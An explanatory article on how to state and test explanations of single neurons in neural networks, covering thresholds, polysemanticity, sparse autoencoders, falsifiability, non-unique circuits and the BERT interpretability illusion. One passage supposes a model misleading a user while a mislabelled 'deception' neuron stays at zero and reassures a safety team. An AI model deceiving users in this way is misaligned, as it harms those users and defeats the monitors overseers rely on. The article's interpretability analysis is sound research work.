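# What counts as a successful explanation of a single neuron in a neural network

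## Neurons, activations and what an explanation of one says

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many units called neurons, and each neuron outputs a number called its activation. Training adjusts the network's weights, the multipliers on its connections, until the outputs are right, but nobody chooses what the individual neurons respond to. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, have nevertheless found neurons whose activations rise in response to recognisable things, such as dogs, curves or years in a text. They then write that a neuron "detects" dogs. Such a statement is an explanation of the neuron, which can be true, partly true or false, and researchers disagree about what evidence would settle which.

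### What a neuron computes

A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products, and applies a fixed function, the nonlinearity, to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes by Feucht and Bau (2024), gives a toy example in which the previous layer outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged as the neuron's activation. A neighbouring neuron with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a sum of about −3.02 from the same three numbers, so its activation is 0.

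The numbers arriving at a layer themselves depend on the input to the whole network, so a neuron's activation is a function of that input. Write $x$ for the input, $h(x)$ for the list of numbers that reaches the neuron's layer, $w$ for the neuron's weights and $f$ for the nonlinearity:

$$a(x) = f\big(w \cdot h(x)\big)$$

Most networks also add a constant to the sum. The formula is exact, and anyone with a copy of the network can evaluate it, but a person learns almost nothing from it because it doesn't show how the earlier layers computed $h(x)$. An explanation is an attempt to describe $a(x)$ in a few words.

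In a convolutional network, for many years the standard design for images, a neuron slides one small grid of weights across the whole image and produces a map of activations, one for each position. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call this map a "channel" and reserve "neuron" for a single position in it, while the more common usage treats the whole channel as the neuron. To get one number per image from a channel, researchers take the map's maximum or average, or they treat each patch of the image as a separate input.

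Language models mostly use the transformer, an architecture that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each. Its layers alternate between attention, which moves information from token to token, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the field, write the feed-forward step as

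$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = f(h W_1)\, W_2$$

Here $h$ is the list of $d$ numbers for one token. The matrix $W_1$ expands it to a longer list, typically $4d$ numbers, and $W_2$ maps that list back to $d$ numbers. A neuron is one entry of the longer list. Neuron $j$ has the activation $a_j = f(h \cdot w_j)$, where $w_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W_1$, and adds $a_j$ times the $j$-th row of $W_2$ to the layer's output. Each neuron therefore has input weights that determine when it fires and output weights that determine what it contributes when it does. It has a separate activation at every token, which depends on the token itself and, through attention, on the surrounding text.

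Saying that a neuron "fires" requires a threshold. Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as firing whenever its activation is positive. Feucht and Bau describe work on image networks that counted only the top 1% of a neuron's activations as firing. A neuron can fire on a large share of inputs under the first threshold but, by definition, on only 1% under the second, so the claim that it "fires on dogs" is incomplete unless the threshold is stated.

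### What an explanation says

David Bau and his colleagues studied a version of VGG-16, an image network, that classifies photographs by scene. They used a separate model to mark where things appear in each picture, then matched a neuron to the thing whose marked areas best overlapped the areas where that neuron's activation was in its top 1%. One neuron matched "snow". For text, Feldhus and Kopf give "references to the 1980s" as a typical explanation. Researchers get such explanations by showing a language model the fragments on which a neuron is most active and asking it to describe what they share.

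Both phrases are input-side explanations, which describe the inputs that make the neuron fire. An output-side explanation describes what the firing does to the network's output. For the snow neuron, one such explanation could be that it helps the network recognise ski resorts, because when Bau and his colleagues set its activation to zero, the network's accuracy on the class "ski resort" fell by 9 to 10%. For a language model, an output-side explanation often names words that become more likely to come next. A tester can artificially raise the activation and see whether the model's predictions shift as described.

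A neuron's input-side and output-side explanations can differ, because the architecture doesn't require the column of $W_1$ and the matching row of $W_2$ to relate to the same subject. For example, the input-side explanation might be that the neuron fires after the words "once upon a", and the output-side explanation that it makes "time" more likely.

Feldhus and Kopf regard output-side tests as the most rigorous because a match between a label and a neuron's inputs is only a correlation. That is a fair point about causes, but input-side tests are still needed. Someone who wants to use a neuron as an alarm has to know which inputs activate it, and evidence about its effects can't show that.

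### When one phrase is not enough

A polysemantic neuron fires on several unrelated kinds of input. According to Feucht and Bau's summary, Wes Gurnee and coauthors searched language models and found such neurons in early layers, each firing on a number of rare multi-token sequences. In the middle layers, they also found neurons that fired on only one subject, such as Python code.

Superposition is a hypothesis about why polysemantic neurons exist, though Feldhus and Kopf write of it as the established cause. A layer with a thousand neurons cannot represent five thousand features with one neuron each, but it can store every feature as a pattern spread over several neurons. The patterns will seldom interfere with each other if few features occur at once.

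If features do lie in patterns, the natural thing to explain is a direction, a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer read as one unit:

$$d(x) = \sum_j v_j\, a_j(x)$$

A single neuron is the special case in which one of the weights $v_j$ is 1 and the rest are 0.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to find directions in a layer's activations. It rebuilds those activations from a much longer list of units, only a few of which may be active at a time. Each unit on the list is an SAE feature, and researchers can label it as they would a neuron. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) caution in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that this decomposition is not unique, so a tidy SAE feature does not prove that the network itself works in those units.

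### Where the practice came from

The habit of naming a cell after what excites it comes from neuroscience. In 1953 Horace Barlow described cells in the frog's retina as bug detectors. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed that cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and that selectivity increases from one stage of processing to the next. Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) set out the general view as five "dogmas", which he called speculative. One is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each matching a pattern of events "of the order of complexity of the events symbolized by a word". Another is that rapid firing in such a neuron means high certainty that its trigger feature is present. Anyone who labels an artificial neuron "dog" and reads a high activation as "definitely a dog" is relying on both assumptions,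 usually without arguing for either.

The strongest evidence for cells like that came from monkeys. In *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”*, Gross (2002) recalls that he and his colleagues at MIT reported neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, that fired selectively to hands and faces. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had predicted such cells in 1967. Physiologists have since set a numerical threshold for calling a cell face-selective. According to *The impact of stimulus size and orientation on individual face coding*, such a cell responds at least twice as strongly to faces as to similar shapes and objects, and continues to do so when the image changes in size or position.

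The term "grandmother cell" began as a joke. Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin told his MIT students a story about a surgeon who finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother and removes them from a patient's brain. The patient remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays but not who cooked them. This is in effect an ablation experiment, with the patient's intact memory of his father as the control. The surgeon then moves on to grandmothers, and "grandmother cell" became the term for any neuron that responds to one specific person or thing.

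Real face cells did not fit the idea of a grandmother cell. Gross reports that even the most selective ones usually fire, if more weakly, to a variety of individual faces, and that they often differ in which aspects of a face affect them. "Face" was therefore a better label for these cells than "this particular face". Gross took this to suggest that groups of cells code a face through their pattern of activity. Barlow had not believed in grandmother cells either. He proposed "cardinal" cells, named because there are more cardinals than popes, and thought that a percept needed a small number of them.

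Over the following decades, groups of neurons came to rival the single neuron as the unit of study. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes neurons in motor areas whose firing follows both the trajectory of a movement and the muscle force behind it, which makes it hard to assign each cell a single variable. In the prefrontal cortex, as Hu and colleagues note, experimenters could still read task variables from the population after excluding the individually selective neurons. Ebitz and Hayden, in *The population doctrine in cognitive neuroscience*, describe the population view as "drawing level" with the single-neuron view, so the older view has not disappeared.

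A label for an artificial neuron can be as vague as the idea of a grandmother cell. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, argues that this vagueness made the idea hard to assess, and that neuroscientists mostly forgot about it and never refuted it outright. Researchers never settled whether such a cell should respond to one's own grandmother or to any grandmother, or whether it should respond to her voice and perfume as well as her face.

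Interpretability has a similar history. In 2009 Dumitru Erhan proposed explaining a neuron by searching all inputs of a fixed magnitude for the one that activates it most. On a network for handwritten digits, the search found lines and curves for early neurons and whole digits for late ones. Bau and his colleagues later attached object labels to neurons using the systematic matching that produced "snow", and other researchers closely studied particular families, such as neurons for curves at given orientations. Some explicitly borrowed from neuroscience. Goh and coauthors found a neuron for Spider-Man in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and compared it to a human neuron, reported in 2005, that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Feucht finds the comparison odd and points out that Gabriel Kreiman, who coauthored the 2005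 paper, now doubts that line of work.

Doubts about single cells also carried over from neuroscience. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) likens the polysemantic neuron to what neuroscientists call mixed selectivity, a cell's response to several features at once. Theorists of the brain tend to admire mixed selectivity because it makes a population's code flexible and expressive, but it also makes individual neurons harder to label. Hu and colleagues add that in image networks a neuron's selectivity has proved a poor predictor of its importance for the task, although interventions have shown that some neurons with clear labels do affect what the network does.

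### Why a label needs a standard

People want these explanations for practical reasons. He and colleagues mention alignment researchers who hope to detect deception in a model, and others who hope to remove faults such as hallucination and bias. They argue that because interpretability is part of engineering, the best measure of understanding is whether it helps people fix existing systems or train better ones.

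A wrong label can mislead people who rely on it. Suppose a safety team finds a neuron whose strongest examples all involve lying, and names it "deception". If the neuron actually fires on text about lying, such as court reports and crime novels, it may stay at zero while the model misleads a user, and the team will take the zero as reassurance. In model editing, switching off a polysemantic neuron to fix one fault also disturbs whatever else the neuron contributed to. Even a correct causal finding may not lead to a repair. He et al. warn that networks can compensate for a disabled part, and that a different mechanism may produce the same behaviour on other inputs.

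Wrong labels are also easy to believe. Feldhus and Kopf report that explanations written by language models are more plausible than those from other methods but are not guaranteed to be faithful, that is, to describe what the network really does. Their wording depends heavily on the prompt and on the model that writes them, and is often too broad. In an example from Gurnee and coauthors, a small language model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger one might have separate neurons for acronyms, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. A reader who looked through the top twenty examples for the acronym neuron would see capital letters in all of them and could reasonably label it "capital letters". That label would fit all twenty examples but wrongly predict that the neuron also fires on the shouting.

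## Stating the explanation so that it can be tested

To catch a mistake like labelling the acronym neuron "capital letters", a researcher must first decide which inputs the label covers. This is easy for "capital letters" but harder for "dogs", because two people who both accept the label may disagree about whether it covers wolves, cartoon dogs and the word "dog" on a sign.

### The explanation as a set of inputs

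Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat an explanation of a language-model neuron as a set of strings. The phrase "years between 2000 and 2003" ordinarily refers to four years, but a language model only ever receives text. They therefore replace the years with all the expressions that refer to them, such as "2000", "2001" and "the year before 2002". Write $S_E$ for this set and $Q$ for the inputs used in the test. The explanation becomes the claim that

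$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in S_E \qquad \text{for every } q \in Q$$

In words, the neuron fires on all of these strings and only these. People can refer to a year in endlessly many ways, so a tester can use only a finite part of $S_E$, and $Q$ must also contain strings from outside $S_E$. Even this simple phrase is ambiguous, because "between" may or may not include 2000 and 2003. Huang and colleagues take it to include them, and remark that such explanations often need further explanation.

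The claim can fail in two directions. If the neuron stays at zero on "2001", the "all" half is false, which Huang and colleagues call a Type I error. If it fires on "pizza", the "only" half is false, a Type II error. Their sample test set consists of the four years in digits, "pizza" and a price of 5.75 dollars. A neuron for any number beginning with "20" would pass on all six, so a serious test needs harder cases:

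| Input | In the set? | The explanation fails if the neuron | Rival explanation the input tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in 2001" | Yes | stays at zero | (none; the basic case) |
| "the year after 1999" | Yes | stays at zero | It matches the digits 2000 to 2003 |
| "in 1999", "in 2004" | No | fires | It responds to a wider range of years |
| "2001 sheep" | No | fires | It matches digits whatever they count |

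For an expression of several tokens, Huang and colleagues take the neuron's highest activation on any of them. A neuron that only matches the digits "2002" would therefore be counted as responding to the meaning of "the year before 2002", so "the year after 1999" is a better test.

It is easy to neglect testing whether a neuron responds only to what its label describes. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) confirmed a label for an image neuron if at least 80% of the pictures showing the labelled thing activated it. Of the 64 neurons tested, 32 passed. One of these, labelled "snowy mountain", fired on 95% of the pictures of snowy mountains, but also on 52.57% of the other pictures. If one picture in a hundred shows a snowy mountain, fewer than 2% of the pictures that activate this neuron would show one. Of the 32 neurons that passed, 29 responded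 significantly more strongly to their target pictures than to others, but that is a much weaker claim than that they responded only to their targets.

Treating labels as sets also helps when the same examples suggest two labels. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) inferred both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" from the images that most activated one neuron in ResNet-18, an image network. When they tested the labels separately, curly coats had an activation rate of 0.98 and small round beards only 0.26.

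Almost no real neuron will satisfy the all-and-only claim perfectly, so researchers usually score how well the neuron and the concept match. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) puts this in a general form by treating the neuron as a function $f(x)$ and the concept as a function $c(x)$ that is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise. An explanation method then searches for the concept most similar to the neuron. This search always returns a concept, even for a neuron that responds to nothing in particular, so the label can fail only if the researcher has stated in advance how good the match has to be.

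### Intuition and falsifiability

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that interpretability researchers too often stop at an intuition without turning it into a falsifiable claim. They accept intuition as a source of hypotheses, but they worry that a striking picture makes people feel they understand a network whether or not it represents the network accurately.

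Leavitt and Morcos borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár, who imagined a neuron that responds to images of random noise. A search for the single input that activates it most may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the television static the neuron responds to. Anyone naming the neuron from that picture would get it wrong. Leavitt and Morcos also discuss saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. Adebayo and coauthors gave networks random weights and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps had looked convincing partly because they emphasised edges, which people notice anyway.

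Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a hypothesis by rewriting one in stages. They start with the claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function, which cannot be proven wrong because nobody has said what would be different if it were false. A slightly better version is that if selectivity matters, researchers should find selective neurons. This could turn out false, but finding some proves little unless researchers know how many would occur by chance, and a network might contain selective neurons that it doesn't need. The next version includes an experiment. If selectivity in single neurons is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy.

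Leavitt and Morcos's strongest version of the hypothesis predicts that ablating a curve-selective neuron should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neuron is. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on directions than on single neurons. If so, removing activity along a curve direction should do more damage than ablating individual neurons. They write that this version separates necessity from sufficiency, which seems too generous because both experiments remove activity, and they themselves point out that ablating single neurons cannot show whether selectivity is sufficient.

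### A ladder of claims

A person who writes that a neuron "detects" the years 2000 to 2003 could mean any of four things, each stronger than the one before:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Firing: it fires on these years | Activations on ordinary text, inside and outside the set | It stays at zero on most mentions of 2001 |
| Detection: it responds to the years and not to something correlated with them | Inputs in which the years and the correlate come apart | It fires on "2001 sheep" |
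| Use: the network treats its firing as a signal of these years | Changes to the activation while the input stays the same | Answers that depend on the year do not change |
| Computation: it works out the year from earlier units in a stated way | Changes to those earlier units and their connections | Removing a supposedly essential unit makes no difference |

A firing claim holds only for inputs like those tested. In ordinary prose most mentions of "2001" are years, so a neuron that matches digits would look like a neuron for years. To claim that the neuron detects years, one has to test it on unusual inputs that separate the two. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that testing whether a model tracks sentiment and topic separately requires texts in which one changes and the other does not. The list of possible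 correlates is open-ended, so anyone who makes a detection claim should state which ones they have ruled out.

Showing that the network uses a neuron requires changing the neuron's activation and checking the effect on the output. Huang and colleagues propose an interchange intervention in which the model reads "The year after 2023 is" while the neuron is set to the activation it had for the year 2000. If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001. One success on a suitable task would be strong evidence, but each failure only lowers confidence, since the neuron might matter for some other task. The test can also be too strict. A neuron that fires equally on every year from 2000 to 2003 doesn't distinguish between those years, so it would fail even if the network used it to recognise the period. A fairer task for that neuron would depend only on whether the year falls in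 that range.

Calling a neuron a "signal" complicates testing because signals can be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three criteria from the philosopher Harding for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent. A tester can check the third criterion by taking activations from an input with the property and inserting them while the model processes an input without it. The model should then be more likely to treat the second input as having the property. Suppose a "dog" neuron fires on a picture of a mop. This is an error under the claim that the neuron fires only on dogs. But if the network then classifies the mop as a dog, the error supports the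 claim that the network uses the neuron as a dog signal. A tester therefore has to state which claim is being tested before counting errors.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes the third criterion. It argues that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain a system's successes and failures, so a test for representation need not include misrepresentation. The insertion experiment is still useful in practice, however one defines representation.

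Joshi and colleagues sort explanatory claims using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. If a description correctly predicts when a unit activates on new text, that is evidence only of an association. A counterfactual claim says what would have happened on the same input if the activation had been different. Doctors cannot repeat a patient's treatment under identical conditions, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that experiments on a network are perfectly reproducible, so a tester can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. It is harder to tell what the result implies for other prompts, and Joshi and colleagues insist that this requires a model of what stays fixed.

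In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They judged the strength of a claim largely by its verbs, and counted "encodes" as one that can have a counterfactual meaning. Huang and colleagues, however, use "encoded" for a purely observational finding and contrast it with "used". Some of the apparent overclaiming may therefore be a difference in vocabulary, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, and writing out the claim in full avoids this ambiguity.

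A computation claim is the most demanding. For a neuron that recognises rectangles, the claim might be that earlier units detect edges, others detect right angles, and the neuron fires when four right angles are present. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the intermediate steps of such an explanation to match the network's activations at each layer. Matching the final output is not enough, because different procedures can produce the same output.

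### Hu and colleagues' principles

Hu and colleagues propose principles for inferring mechanisms, P0 to P5, that are mostly about the gaps between such claims. P0 is that every inference depends on how the researcher measured. For example, activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another, and its results can change with how researchers corrupt the input and which metric they choose. A claim about a neuron likewise includes the firing threshold and the test inputs.

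P1 is to treat the object of study as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the rest of the layer carries the same information, and one who finds a pattern across the layer should check whether a few neurons carry the same information on their own. P2 is to distinguish information that is present from information the system uses. For example, experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

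P3 is the difference between having an effect and having a particular role. When experimenters briefly silence a song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing immediately gets worse, but its singing recovers after a permanent lesion. Sudden silencing disrupts downstream circuits too, so the immediate effect doesn't reliably show what the region itself does. To establish a role, a researcher needs to predict where an intervention's effects should appear and what should stay unchanged.

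P4 concerns how the parts depend on one another. In mice preparing a movement, activity in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicts that movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the original pattern. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Evidently, either side could maintain the plan and restore the other. An experimenter who had silenced only one side might have concluded that the plan did not depend on that side, and a tester who ablates one of two redundant neurons can make the same mistake.

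Under P5, the researcher looks for what stays the same when conditions change, then reconsiders the original object of study. Some algorithms stay fairly constant across training and model size even though different components carry them out. A claim that a network has some unit for curly coats may therefore still hold after retraining, even if a claim about one numbered neuron does not. Hu and colleagues accept that a single study may address only some of these questions, and the principles set no threshold for success. They are more useful for finding the claim that the evidence supports than for deciding whether an explanation is good enough.

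### Vague phrases and formal languages

All of this assumes that the phrase picks out a definite set, and many phrases don't. Huang and colleagues examined explanations that GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. One explanation is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which could cover all sentence-ending punctuation or only periods. If the neuron stays at zero on a question mark, the explanation is wrong about that input on the first reading but right on the second. Another is "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", which leaves unclear whether the neuron should activate on 1975.

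More than 30% of the explanations contain the words "related to". In "mentions of pizza and related food items", the related items could be pizza toppings, other Italian dishes or both. This vagueness makes the explanation harder to refute, because a defender can fit almost any result by choosing the reading afterwards. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their tests, which is fair to the explanations but means their error rates apply only to clear cases.

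People can usually resolve such ambiguities by asking each other what they meant. Huang and colleagues think this is impractical for large numbers of machine-written explanations and suggest that an existing formal language, such as a programming language, might work better. The drawback is that readers would have to learn it.

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried a compromise in *Semantic Regexes*. Their language has three basic elements. A symbol matches an exact string, a lexeme matches the forms of a word ("color", "colors", "coloring"), and a field matches a category, so the field "color" covers "red" and "blue". Users can put elements in sequence, offer alternatives, make an element optional or restrict the whole expression to a context such as politics. A feature described in natural language as "the sequence 54 indicating a year, time, or numeric reference" becomes the symbol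 "54".

Boggust and colleagues tested the language on SAE features from GPT-2 and Gemma 2, with GPT-4o-mini both writing and scoring the descriptions. The formal descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary English ones, although the researchers could show this statistically for every set of features on only one of their measures. The formal descriptions were also more consistent. When the model described the same feature repeatedly from different samples of text, it produced identical descriptions 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two methods that used English. The researchers also asked 24 AI experts from their own institution to read a description and write phrases that should or should not activate the feature. After a short introduction and one example, the experts did as well or better with the formal description on 9 of 12 features, which weakens the objection about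 training, at least for experts.

The formal notation removes "specifically" and "related to", and a program can check its symbols, but its fields are still English words that someone has to interpret. Boggust and colleagues' own example of a failure is the field "musician", for a feature that fires on names like Taylor Swift. A reader would reasonably expect "guitarist" to activate it too. A careful English sentence can be quite precise: "In news text, the activation exceeds zero on expressions for a calendar year from 2000 to 2003 inclusive, and on no others." A short label for reading, with a sentence like this and some borderline cases attached, would address most of Huang and colleagues' complaint without a new language.

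### Whether a correct explanation must be the only one

Several different explanations may pass the same tests, even when each is precise. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search exhaustively for circuits, the subsets of neurons and connections that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85 with perfect accuracy, and each had on average 535.8 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for parts of the network that matched them under intervention. This search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

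Part of the surplus of explanations arises because any explanation of a neuron involves choosing what counts as firing. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 1.1 when both are. With a firing threshold of 0.2 it computes "or", and with a threshold of 0.8 it computes "and". Fixing the threshold and the inputs leaves only one correct account of when the neuron fires, though many phrases may describe it. Several accounts of what the neuron contributes to the whole computation may still fit.

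In these experiments, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues admit that the problem might not carry over to large language models, but they think anyone who expects it to vanish should show why. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't reliably solve this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which a symmetry of the model swaps two minimal explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry can favor one over the other.

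One response is that uniqueness doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good if it lets people predict and control the network. They point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has an idealised explanation in terms of its own internal structure, but agree that the best explanation for a given person depends on their purpose and the precision they need. For example, someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a cruder explanation than someone who must guarantee its safety.

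Unlike the two formulations of mechanics, which agree on every prediction, two explanations of a neuron may agree only on the inputs that somebody has tried. Joshi and colleagues argue, against the pragmatic view, that success on a test justifies trusting an explanation on other inputs only if the test has ruled out rivals that would fail on them. On a collection of newspapers that ends in 2003, "years between 2000 and 2003" and "years from 2000 onwards" are equally accurate and useful labels. At least one of them will be wrong on newspapers from 2010, but tests on the older collection cannot determine which.

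## Choosing the inputs on which the neuron is examined

The newspaper collection that ends in 2003 is an example of a probing dataset, the set of inputs on which a researcher records a neuron's activations. Something missing from that set can neither suggest an explanation nor refute one. Researchers have four main ways to find what excites a neuron. They can look up the inputs in a dataset that activate it most strongly, sample inputs from across its whole range of activations, compute an artificial input that excites it, or write inputs to test a guess.

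### The strongest examples in a dataset

The most common method is to run the network on a large dataset, sort the inputs by the neuron's activation and look at the top few. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes two versions of this method for language models. In the first, which Bills and coauthors introduced in 2023, researchers give the language model that writes the explanation the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, with each token's activation rescaled to a 0 to 10 range. Earlier work suggested that using more than 5 to 10 passages helps little. In the second, researchers store the 1,000 highest activations and draw 15 passages from them at random, which makes the selection slightly more varied.

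The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly are real and quick to collect. But every neuron has a top ten, even one that doesn't respond selectively to anything. Ji and colleagues noticed that some highly ranked images had activations that were low relative to the neuron's median, so they checked the ratio of activation to median as well as the rank. The dataset may also lack whatever the neuron responds to, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out. The list leaves out weaker activations, which is why *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) objects to studies in which people rate a description against the top inputs alone.

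### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Even a clear pattern in the top examples can be an accident of the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studied BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT's last layer produces 768 numbers at a special token that researchers often use to represent the whole sentence, and Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each number as a neuron. People interpret these numbers in the same way as hidden units in a feed-forward layer, though the two are different.

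The researchers used 624,712 sentences from four collections: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other samples from Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. On Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, characters took things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Anyone who had seen the top sentences from only one of these collections would have had a convincing label for the neuron.

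To find out how common this was, two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted any property that several of the sentences shared, such as a subject, a phrase or a similar length. Each set contained the sentences that most strongly activated a randomly chosen neuron, those that most strongly activated a direction with random weights, or sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they had been chosen for strong activation or at random.

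| Ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Most neurons looked meaningful within a single collection. Where annotators found a pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences, an average of 6.8 fitted it, compared with 5.05 in the random sets. But the patterns usually changed from one collection to another, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

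Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested this without annotators. They divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given token became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. For the 915 tokens common enough to test, this happened for 23 to 30% of neuron-token pairs within a single collection, against 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce across four collections, so some neurons do follow something general, but a pattern found in one collection doesn't reliably show which neurons these are.

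One cause of the illusion is that the collections differ so much. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's numbers which collection a sentence came from, with high accuracy, so each collection covers only a small region of what BERT can represent. Another cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The neighbours of whichever sentence lies furthest along a direction therefore tend to rank high too, and they share a subject even if the direction has nothing to do with that subject. Bolukbasi and colleagues scored how closely the top sentences resembled such a neighbourhood, on a scale that runs to 1. The average score was 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. The difference was statistically significant, though both scores are low.

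Annotators also contributed to the illusion. Some found about one pattern for every two directions they examined, while one found 1.6 per direction. A few odd sentences also recurred across neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the sentences that most strongly activated 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all the top-ten places. Removing even the most unusual 10% did not eliminate the illusion.

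The most damaging result is that annotators found patterns in random directions as often as in single neurons. Nobody would expect the network to have reserved a random combination of neurons for one concept. A pattern in the top ten inputs therefore can't show that a neuron, or a better-chosen combination of neurons, is a special unit.

A polysemantic neuron could also produce different patterns in different collections, because each collection might contain only one of the things it responds to. A researcher could separate the two accounts by collecting Wikipedia sentences about the meaning of songs. These sentences should activate neuron 221 more than other Wikipedia sentences do if the neuron responds to that subject among others, but they need not if the Quora pattern came only from a local cluster.

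The study was small, and Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at earlier layers only informally, but a related problem appears in later models. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had language models write and score explanations of SAE features in two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They then changed the text collection, or drew different examples from the same one. Their reliability measure is near 1 if a feature keeps its score relative to other features, and they count anything below 0.5 as poor. Changing the collection gave values from 0.02 to 0.41, depending on the model and type of score, and redrawing the examples gave −0.08 to 0.35. Some instability across collections may be reasonable, since a feature for program code might score differently on Wikipedia, but this can't explain the instability when the examples come from the same collection.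 The wording of the explanations stayed similar throughout, so comparing them would not have revealed that the scores were unstable.

### Sampling the whole range of activations

Using several datasets doesn't help with weaker activations if the researcher still reads only the top of each list. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this leaves out. They took ResNet-50, an image network, and set one channel at a time to zero while the network classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. For each photograph $x$, they averaged the changes in accuracy and in loss (a measure of how wrong the network's probabilities are), each as a fraction of the network's total. Write $I(x)$ for this average. With $N$ photographs sorted from the strongest activation to the weakest, the share of the channel's effect that comes from the top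 fraction $\beta$ is

$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N} |I(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |I(x_{(i)})|}$$

If every photograph mattered equally, this share would equal $\beta$. The averages were:

| Strongest images included | Share of effect, all layers | Share of effect, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.52% | 2.01% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
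| 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

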